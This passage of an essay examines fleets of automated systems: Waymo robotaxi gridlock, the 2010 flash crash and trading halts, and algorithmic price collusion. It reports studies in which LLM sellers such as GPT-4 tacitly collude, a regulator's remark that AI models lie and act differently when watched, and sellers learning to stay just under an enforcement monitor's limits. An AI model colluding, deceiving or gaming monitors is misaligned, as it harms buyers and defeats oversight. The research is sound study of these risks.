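In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants would have to free these cars in the right order, which is hard if the company's system handles each car separately. Smith suggested that cars might also have stayed stuck because they lost their connection, as the outage also hit mobile networks, or because they rejected the assistants' suggestions as unsafe. Waymo's explanation supports the overloaded queue as a cause but does not rule out the others.

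Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began sending the cars information about outages so they would cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. This reduces requests during a power cut, but not in other emergencies that stop many cars at once.

### The Fourth of July

One came less than seven months later, on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people went to see the Independence Day fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed, many visitors lost phone service, and dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end, as described in ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

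Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, told the station that a car without a connection cannot get help. He said that even if the cars were connected, Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at the same time.

Slow traffic, stranded cars and blocked roads then made one another worse. A line of stalled Waymos filled Edie Road, one of the Presidio's few connecting roads. Some cars sat in traffic until their batteries ran out, and then only a tow truck could clear them. Waymo confirmed that some batteries had run out but did not say how many cars were affected (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*).

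It is uncertain how much of the delay the robotaxis caused. Uber, a competitor, told the city's supervisors that 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 pm, and that this was twice as bad as during a busy air show the previous October. Traffic was terrible, but the two crowds were different and the figure does not separate Waymo's share. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". A proper estimate would require simulating the same evening without the robotaxis, similar to the reruns Psarou and colleagues used to measure the delay each car caused in Ingolstadt.

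Robotaxis that block the road are most dangerous in an emergency. Maxwell reports that city leaders in Austin said Waymo cars obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to attend to stalled robotaxis, which keeps them from other work. After an earthquake or during a large fire, hundreds of stalled cars could block the streets at once, a risk that Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised after the December outage. Crash statistics do not include patients who die because an ambulance arrives late.

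### Rules for one car and rules for a fleet

In July 2026 San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for statewide standards. He wanted companies to share more information before, during and after major events, and to prove that their cars could cope with large incidents. He also asked for working overrides, because those meant for public safety staff had reportedly failed on 4 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Barmann notes that Lurie summed up his approach as "prove it before you deploy it" and did not seek a full ban at major events. Mandelman wanted state regulators to consider such a ban.

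California had already changed its rules that spring to let police cite the operators of driverless cars. From 1 July, the new rules also let authorities use emergency geofencing, which closes an area to the cars electronically, but neither measure prevented the gridlock three days later.

At the end of July, Kevin Mullin, who represents an area south of San Francisco in Congress, proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes or backing up intersections (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Mayor Lurie and the city's transit and public safety officials supported the bill. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, observes that this was a notable step for Lurie, who had championed Waymo's expansion.

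| Measure | Status | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Police citations | Adopted in California | What one car does |
| Emergency geofencing | Available in California from 1 July 2026 | Where every car may go during an emergency |
| Freeway ban | In force for Waymo in California | Where the whole fleet may go |
| Ban during major events | Sought by Mandelman | Whether the fleet may operate at all |
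| Proof of handling large incidents | Sought by Lurie | The fleet's readiness, with no stated threshold |
| Federal standards | Proposed by Mullin | Mostly what one car does |

The geofence and the two bans are fleet-level limits, and Lurie's test would be one if the state set a numerical threshold for it. An inspector could check most of Mullin's standards on a single car, though several cars together may cause a backup at an intersection. As reported, none of the measures caps how many robotaxis may enter a district or how long they may block a lane.

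Such a cap would not be hard to write. Suppose a company has 30 assistants who take two minutes per request, and a rule requires every stopped car to move again within four minutes. The company could then have at most 60 cars in an area that could lose its signals all at once. It could meet the rule by hiring more assistants or sending fewer cars. TCAS already does something similar, with each unit counting its neighbours and transmitting less as the number grows.

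A ban is simpler but more disruptive for riders. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that restrictions at major events could work briefly in some situations, but that a permanent service has to get a night cleaner home and a hospital technician to work. Meanwhile, Hubbard reports that in mid-August, six weeks after the gridlock, California's utilities commission let Waymo expand into an area covering 18 counties.

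### Empty miles and other slow changes

Gridlock is obvious within minutes, but changes in how people travel take years to appear. The best evidence so far concerns miles driven without a rider. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18% more than in the previous quarter, although its rides fell by 3%. The cars had no rider for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard offers several possible reasons, including that the fleet grew faster than demand and that cars were preparing for new areas, but the data are not enough to determine which is right. If the fleet has outgrown demand, the share of miles without a rider could fall again, as it did when the service was younger.

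These figures work out to 3.9 empty miles per ride, and the average ride is 4.25 miles. A passenger who would otherwise have driven the same route therefore puts almost twice as many vehicle miles on the road. The empty miles also reduce the safety benefit, but most of it remains. At the rates in Waymo's table, 8.2 robotaxi miles produce about 66% fewer injury crashes than 4.25 miles by human drivers, compared with an 82% reduction over equal distances.

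That calculation assumes the passenger would otherwise have used a private car. A passenger who would have taken another ride-hailing car adds less traffic, because those cars also drive empty between passengers, while one who would have walked or taken a bus adds the whole 8.2 miles. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, and cites studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce traffic. The 80% threshold is too low for trips that replace driving, because crashes would rise only if more than five robotaxi miles replaced each human-driven mile. The threshold does not apply to trips that replace walking or the bus.

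Nobody appears to have measured whether robotaxis are taking people off buses and trains or bringing them to stations. Waymo's figures and California's filings cover rides, miles and collisions, but not how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. The number of trips in each neighbourhood is also withheld from the filings, so outsiders cannot tell which streets have gained traffic.

There is even less evidence about pedestrians, whose habits Lambert expected driverless cars to change. The 93% reduction in injury crashes may come entirely from better driving, or partly from people who distrust the cars and wait for them to pass. These explanations can't be distinguished from crash counts alone. Data on near misses would help, since San Francisco residents have reported close calls involving schoolchildren and wheelchair users, but an Arizona bill requiring companies to report near misses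 failed. A city could learn more by filming the same crossings every year, in districts with many robotaxis and districts with few, and timing how long people wait before they step off the kerb.

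## Trading algorithms: the 2010 flash crash and automatic trading halts

Financial exchanges record every order and trade, so investigators could reconstruct in detail what happened on 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

Two kinds of trading program interacted that afternoon. Large investors use execution algorithms, which split a big order into small pieces and feed them into the market. High-frequency traders use much faster programs that buy and sell all day for tiny gains and rarely hold anything for long.

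### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

The CFTC, which regulates US futures, and the SEC, which regulates US shares, published a joint report in September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints its summary. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled traders all day, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

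At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it already owned. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

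| Time (p.m.) | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up, and the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, 49% of the volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange halts trading |
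| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes while prices are rising |

The amount of selling alone cannot explain the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes after it. Its pace rose from about 2,700 contracts a minute to 6,700, yet prices went up because buyers had returned.

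A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data or news they had missed. A single firm loses little by pausing and may avoid a disaster. But so many firms paused, cut back or withdrew at the same time that some shares had no serious buyers left. Waymo's cars blocked streets in a similar way when they all stopped to ask for confirmation.

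Sell orders were then matched with stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. Trades below that threshold stood, so an investor whose shares sold at half their 2:40 price kept the loss.

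### How selling led to faster selling

The sell program and the high-frequency traders formed a feedback loop. The program's sales raised trading volume, the traders raised it further by reselling what they had bought, and the program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

A small model shows when this gets out of hand. Suppose other investors trade *B* contracts a minute, the program sells a share *s* of the previous minute's volume, and whoever buys those contracts resells a share *r* of them within the minute. The next buyers do the same, so each contract from the program adds 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) to the volume. Total volume in minute *t* is then

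*V*ₜ = *B* + *sV*ₜ₋₁/(1 − *r*).

Extra volume changes by a factor of *s*/(1 − *r*) each minute. If that factor is below 1, the program's pace settles down. With *s* = 9%, the program keeps accelerating once buyers resell 91% or more of what they buy. The requirement that the factor stay below 1 resembles string stability in a line of cars, with minutes in place of vehicles.

The table assumes that *B* is 10,000 and that volume was also 10,000 in the minute before the program started.

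| Share resold | Contracts sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 1,062 | 1,091 | 1,096 | 1,097 |
| 90% | 900 | 1,710 | 2,439 | 3,095 | 3,686 |
| 95% | 900 | 2,520 | 5,436 | 10,685 | 20,133 |

In the last row, the program sells almost 40,000 contracts in five minutes, although the number of investors who want to keep them has not changed. A program that sold a steady 900 a minute would raise the volume only to 28,000. The joint report includes a similar lesson, that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, which is how easily people can trade without moving the price.

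The model leaves out prices and applies one resale share to the whole market. High-frequency traders resold almost everything they bought in the seconds before the halt, but they did only about half the trading. Other buyers kept more of what they bought, so the real loop was probably weaker than the one in the last row.

### Who caused the crash?

The program accounted for less than half of the selling by investors who were reducing their holdings. Between 2:32 and 2:45, these investors sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while investors who were building up holdings bought only about 50,000. Other traders had to buy the remaining 30,000 or so.

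In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues asked why high-frequency traders did not absorb the selling. They used confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May to classify more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Only 16 accounts counted as high-frequency traders, but they made up 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so the 75,000 on sale were far beyond their capacity.

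The study also compared changes in traders' holdings with price changes, second by second. High-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, both during the crash and on the days before. Slower market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash. The comparison does not establish causation, since prices and holdings affect each other. But it suggests that an inspector who examined the high-frequency programs on 5 May would have found no difference between them and the programs that ran on 6 May.

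In 2015, suspicion also fell on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, when US prosecutors charged him with spoofing, which is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to give a false impression of supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his software kept four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the lowest price on offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that hardly anyone could buy from him. On 6 May, these orders made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall.

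Sarao made about $879,000 that day, according to the criminal complaint reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*. The 2010 investigators missed him. James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, said they had all the orders but did not look for spoofing, according to Treasury & Risk's *trading abuses go unpunished* (2015).

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. He did not plead guilty to causing the crash, and the spoofing count in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) concerns a day in March 2014.

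Aldrich and colleagues doubted that his orders could have caused it. They examined every E-mini order to the millisecond and found the imbalance, but far from the current price. On the days they sampled, imbalances that far away had little or no relation to later price changes. They preferred the regulators' explanation of a nervous market and a badly executed sale, though they could not rule out that some programs had reacted to the distant orders.

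They also suggested that the market may have been so fragile that any of millions of actions could have set off the fall. If so, the usual counterfactual test, which asks whether the crash would have happened without a given action, is little help in preventing future crashes. Removing Sarao's orders, or even the sell program, might have stopped this crash but left the market just as vulnerable to the next unusual order.

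### Rules for each trader

Some of the remedies apply to individual firms. Since the crash, US regulators have required brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed a credit limit or look like errors in price or size. European rules that took effect in 2018 also require firms to test algorithms away from the live market and to have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

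These controls suit cases where a firm's own software malfunctions. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, released faulty code that sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. A limit on the firm's total exposure, or a kill switch with someone ready to use it, could have prevented most of the loss.

The 2010 sell program would have been harder to catch. It did what its users had asked, in small orders at market prices, so each order would probably have passed an ordinary check on price or size. The European rules require firms to test that an algorithm will not contribute to disorderly trading, but such a test could find the 2010 problem only if it included other firms' programs and how much they resell. Replaying recorded prices would not be enough, because they do not react to the program's sales.

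### Price bands and halts

The exchange can apply other remedies to everyone who trades there, such as the halt on 6 May. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the Chicago exchange paused trading whenever a chain of stop orders would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6%. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set a new price.

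The wider market also had trading halts, but none was triggered on 6 May. They required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, and after 2:30 p.m. a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. After the crash, regulators first added a five-minute pause for any large company's shares that moved 10% in five minutes. In 2012 they approved the present system of price bands and lower thresholds for market-wide halts.

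| Control | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | An order breaks a limit on price, size or credit | The broker's system blocks the order |
| Kill switch | Staff or monitoring software detect a fault | The firm's outstanding orders disappear |
| Price band | A trade would fall outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for others | The trade cannot happen; if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
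| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes at the first two levels (before 3:25 p.m.) and for the rest of the day at the third |

A 5% band around Accenture's price of $39.98 would have blocked any sale below $37.98, at least until the average price used to set the band had moved. A pause also gives firms time to check their data and return to the market.

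It is less clear that the five-second halt caused the recovery in 2010. The price began to rise almost immediately afterwards, which is some evidence that it did. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later. Shortly after the halt, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be labelled as late. Traders may have returned to the market because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The joint report did not consider data delays a primary cause of the crash, and Aldrich and colleagues called their evidence preliminary.

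### August 2015 and March 2020

The price bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after a slump in China. The S&P 500 fell by about 5%, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but the bands set off almost 1,300 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds.

The pauses made some price falls worse. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and traders normally keep its price close to the basket's value by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With many of the shares paused or not yet open, traders could not tell what a fund was worth, so they stopped buying. Some funds fell by more than 30% although their holdings had fallen far less, which triggered more pauses. Encyclopedia.pub describes the post-2010 rules as inadequate to protect investors that day. Each pause followed its rule correctly, but nobody had designed the pauses to work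 in such numbers. The exchanges later agreed on a common way to reopen paused shares.

As the pandemic spread, 7% falls in the S&P 500 triggered market-wide trading halts on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Each halt lasted 15 minutes, and trading resumed in an orderly way. Prices kept falling after some of the halts. Halts are meant to prevent a collapse caused by a lack of buyers, so these further falls don't show that the halts failed if the news justified lower prices.

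Critics argue that trading halts can cause the falls they are meant to contain. An investor who sees the market down 6% may sell immediately for fear that a halt will block sales for 15 minutes or the rest of the day. If enough people do this, the market reaches the threshold for a halt sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China introduced rules that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reached the first threshold soon after opening and the second within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rules after four days of trading.

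The American thresholds are further apart, so traders have less reason to rush to sell after the first halt. On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 closed 12% down without reaching the 13% threshold, so any magnet effect was too weak to pull it down the last percentage point. There is less evidence about a magnet effect as the market approaches 7%. Three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, before traders had much time to try to sell ahead of each other, and only the one on 18 March came in the middle of the day. Nobody can rerun those days without the halts, so a small magnet effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

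### AI traders that react alike

Supervisors now worry that trading programs relying on similar AI models could make similar decisions. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised this concern in April 2025 and also warned that a program might learn to profit from market stress and so help cause it. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that AI agents reacting in unison could amplify market swings and might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

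Some arithmetic shows why similarity matters. Suppose 100 traders each place orders that vary with a standard deviation of one unit, where buying is positive and selling negative. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two traders' orders, the standard deviation of their combined order is

√(100(1 + 99*ρ*)).

If 100 trading programs each place orders with a standard deviation of one unit, the standard deviation of their combined orders is 10 units if they act independently, 46 if the correlation between any two programs' orders is 0.2, and 100 if they all do the same thing. Each program's own orders vary by the same amount in every case, so a supervisor who tested the programs separately could not tell a calm market from a dangerous one. Similar arithmetic applies when many employers screen applicants with the same software.

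The concern became more prominent in November 2026, when Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Neither warning identifies a crash that AI agents have already caused.

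Plans for testing are at an early stage. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to study whether AI agents herd, meaning they follow one another or make the same move together. *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, a report in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞, explains that the study also covers possible safeguards, including trading halts and kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a broader test.

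The Bank's 2027 resilience test will include threats from advanced AI, focusing on cyber incidents and disrupted services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Because the test addresses a different danger, a bank could do well in it and still run a trading agent that sells at the same moment as everyone else's.

To measure *ρ*, a supervisor could give many firms' agents the same simulated news and compare their orders. The supervisor would then have to let the agents trade with one another, because a modest initial correlation could grow as each agent reacted to a falling price. The same simulation could test a kill switch. Switching off one faulty agent protects the market from its orders, but switching off fifty might remove most of the buyers, as the firms' automatic pauses did in 2010.

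Agents may trade differently in real markets than in simulations. Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. Supervisors would therefore also need to compare the agents' orders in the test with their orders on live exchanges during real shocks.

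## Pricing algorithms: higher prices without an agreement

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Either could win customers by cutting its price, but if the other matches the cut within the hour, both soon sell about as much petrol as before at a lower price. Owners who expect this may keep their prices high without ever discussing it. Drivers then pay more every week, although an inspector would find no fault with either station.

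Software can make it easier to keep prices high without an agreement. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that a program can detect a rival's price cut and respond almost at once, so the rival has little time to profit from it. A program that learns from experience may also come to respond this way when its owner has told it only to pursue profit.

### How simple programs learn to keep prices high

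Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two copies of a simple learning program in a simulated market, each maximising its own profit. The program, a Q-learning algorithm, keeps a table of scores. Each score *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. After every period the program updates the score it has just used:

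new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *π* is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the best score available there. The learning rate *α* sets how far one result moves the score, and *δ* sets how much next period's profit counts compared with this period's. If *α* = 0.15, *δ* = 0.95, the old score is 5, the seller earns 0.30, and the best score in the new situation is 5.2, then the new score is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04.

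The program charges either the price with the highest score or a random price, which lets it test other options. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price starts at 100% and falls to 37% after 250,000 periods and 2% after a million.

Each product costs 1 to make. Customers choose between two similar products or buy neither, so a cheaper seller gains customers without taking all of them. Sellers who considered only the current period would charge about 1.47, while a single owner of both products would charge about 1.92. The programs choose from 15 prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92. The situation *s* consists of the two prices from the previous period, so each program has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores to learn, one for each price it could choose in each situation.

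To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues use an index called the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If sellers earn 140 in a market where competition would give them 100 and a monopoly 150, the profit gain is 40/50 = 0.8. The competitive baseline is easy to calculate in a simulation because the researcher knows costs and demand. In a real market, someone has to estimate both.

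Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and the average profit gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination. Among pairs that settled on a single shared price, the most common price was 1.78. At that price, the profit gain is about 0.87 and customers pay 21% more than they would under competition.

| Change to the main experiment | Average profit gain |
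|---|---|
| None (two sellers) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Next period's profit counts for only 35% of this period's | 0.16 |

High prices do not prove collusion, because two badly trained programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. After learning had finished, the researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both then raised their prices back to the old level, usually within five to seven periods.

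The demand formula shows why a price cut is unprofitable. When both sellers charge 1.78, each earns about 0.32 a period. A seller that cuts to 1.58 earns about 0.35 while its rival stays at 1.78. In the next period, both charge about 1.55 and earn 0.25 each. The seller that cut its price therefore loses more than twice what it gained, and profits stay low until prices recover. The punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

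Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish rivals, and they ended up close to competitive prices. Short-sighted programs did too (last row of the table). Most of the short-sighted programs' profit gain of 0.16 could come from the coarse list of prices, since rounding the competitive price up to the next listed price gives a gain of 0.12.

Some economists doubt that the programs reliably learn to collude. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites den Boer and colleagues, who examined the same algorithm and found the evidence insufficient, and Abada and Lambin, who showed that prices can look collusive because programs have explored too little. Shoppers pay the same either way, but the remedies differ, because more exploration would lower prices only if too little exploration had raised them.

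A more practical objection is that learning is very slow. With middling settings, it took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes, though prices began to rise much sooner. A company could train its program in advance, but when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which could still be several months.

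### German petrol stations

Germany makes petrol stations disclose their prices, so economists could look for the same effect in a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied this market after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Harrington (2024) names one widely adopted product, from a2i Systems.

No public record showed which stations used such software, so the researchers inferred it from four habits:

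- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes
- how strongly its price followed the cost of crude oil
- how strongly its price followed the local weather.

For each habit, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

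Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a manager might buy the software when local profits were about to rise anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters' decisions depend less on conditions at any one station. This method works only if the brand did not change something else at the same time, such as its general pricing policy.

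| Stations compared | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Adopters on average | About 15% higher |
| Adopters with no local rival | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations where only some adopt | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations where all adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

A station's margin is the difference between what it charges for fuel and what it pays for it. If the margin is 8 cents a litre, raising it by 40% adds about 3 cents to the pump price.

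The pattern suggests weaker competition, because better demand prediction alone should have raised margins at stations without rivals too. Where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow a rival's price increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulations. A regulator who tested the software at one station while its rivals set prices by hand would probably have found no effect.

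Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands. The data do not show which product each station used. Margins may have risen because local rivals shared a supplier, or because separate programs learned to respond to one another.

### Language models as sellers

Large language models come already trained, so the objection about slow learning does not apply to them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each model set the price of one product in each of 300 periods. It received the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, along with its own earlier notes. The two could not communicate, and neither received the demand formula or any hint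 that its rival was a program.

The researchers compared two sets of instructions that both made long-run profit the top priority. One also included a warning not to do anything that undermines profitability, while the other included a note that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each version, prices ended up above the competitive level. The warning led to much higher prices than the note, with profits close to those of a monopoly.

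A shopkeeper could write either version without thinking of collusion. Asking the model about the risk would not help much. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

The models' notes partly explain the high prices. Few notes mentioned price wars, but most of those recommended avoiding them. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. This raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount.

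Evidence that the models punished each other for price cuts is weaker. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, when one seller's price fell by 0.10, the other's next price fell by only about 0.01 on average. Q-learning programs that had settled at a price of 1.78 lowered it by about 13% after a rival's forced cut. The models' average response may hide stronger reactions to large cuts, but the prospect of a price war probably kept prices up more than actual retaliation did.

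Fish and colleagues tried to lower prices by telling the models to prefer early profits to later ones, because the threat of retaliation should matter less to a seller that puts less weight on future profits. Prices hardly changed, and the notes contained more references to price wars.

In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79. Profits averaged 27.2, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under a monopoly, which gives a profit gain of 0.43. GPT-5.2 therefore colluded less successfully than GPT-4, but its prices were still well above the competitive level.

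Sellers also don't need to be identical for prices to be high. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different sets of instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, though the one told about undercutting charged less and earned more. In a model by Brown and MacKay, prices can rise when sellers update them at different speeds, because a slow seller gains little from a low price if a faster rival will always undercut it. This is not collusion in the sense Calvano and colleagues use, because it doesn't require sellers to punish price cuts, but buyers still pay more.

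The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, with few sellers and stable costs. Calvano and colleagues found that random entry and exit weakened collusion more than any other market change they tried. The German study is the best evidence from a real market, but it covers one unusual product whose prices rivals can watch all day.

### A written ban and an enforced one

If a few harmless words can raise prices, a shopkeeper might hope to lower them by adding a ban on collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared such a ban with rules that a separate program enforced. They used a market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where two language-model sellers decide how much of two goods to produce and the price depends on the total:

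price = 100 − (total output of the good)/2.

Two sellers can each make the same two goods. One makes the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other seller's costs are the reverse. If they compete, each good sells for about 63 and each seller earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only the good it can make for 40, and produces the most profitable amount, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. They can divide the market this way without exchanging messages, because each can see what the other produces.

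The experiment included 90 runs under each set of rules. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 on how much the sellers divided the market compared with competition.

| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban in each seller's instructions | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Public rules with monitoring and fines | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference overall. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average score even rose, from 2.93 to 3.60.

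Under the enforced rules, a program monitored what the sellers produced but not their reasoning. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. The sellers received a notice of their standing every round and could earn back good standing. This is an environment-level control, like a trading halt.

The designers reasoned that fines deter collusion if *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* is its cost, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, colluding adds about 356 in profit a round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so under this condition it deters a seller that expects to be fined in at least 57% of rounds. With a 100% fine, the threshold drops to about 20% of rounds.

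Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of identical models did, and the enforced rules reduced market division in both kinds of pair. This is further evidence that collusion does not require identical software.

The improvement may look larger than it was, because the monitor and the score both relied on how concentrated and specialised production was. Sellers could lower their scores by learning to stay just below the monitor's limits. Dividing a market also does not always raise prices. In the 2024 experiment, one seller often made about 80 units of a good and the other about 5. The formula would then give a price of 57.5, which is lower than under competition. To protect buyers, a regulator would have to measure prices as well as market shares.

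### Auditing one seller at a time

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that uses a seller's own price records. It measures regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by charging different prices while other sellers' prices stayed the same. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the other price that would have earned the most on the same occasions. An algorithm passes if its calibrated regret, the average gain from these replacements, is close to zero.

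Suppose both sellers in the market studied by Calvano and colleagues charge 1.78. Either could have earned about 10% more by charging 1.58 if the other had kept its price at 1.78, so each has high regret and fails the audit. The audit deliberately excludes the retaliation that would actually have followed, because the threat of retaliation keeps prices high.

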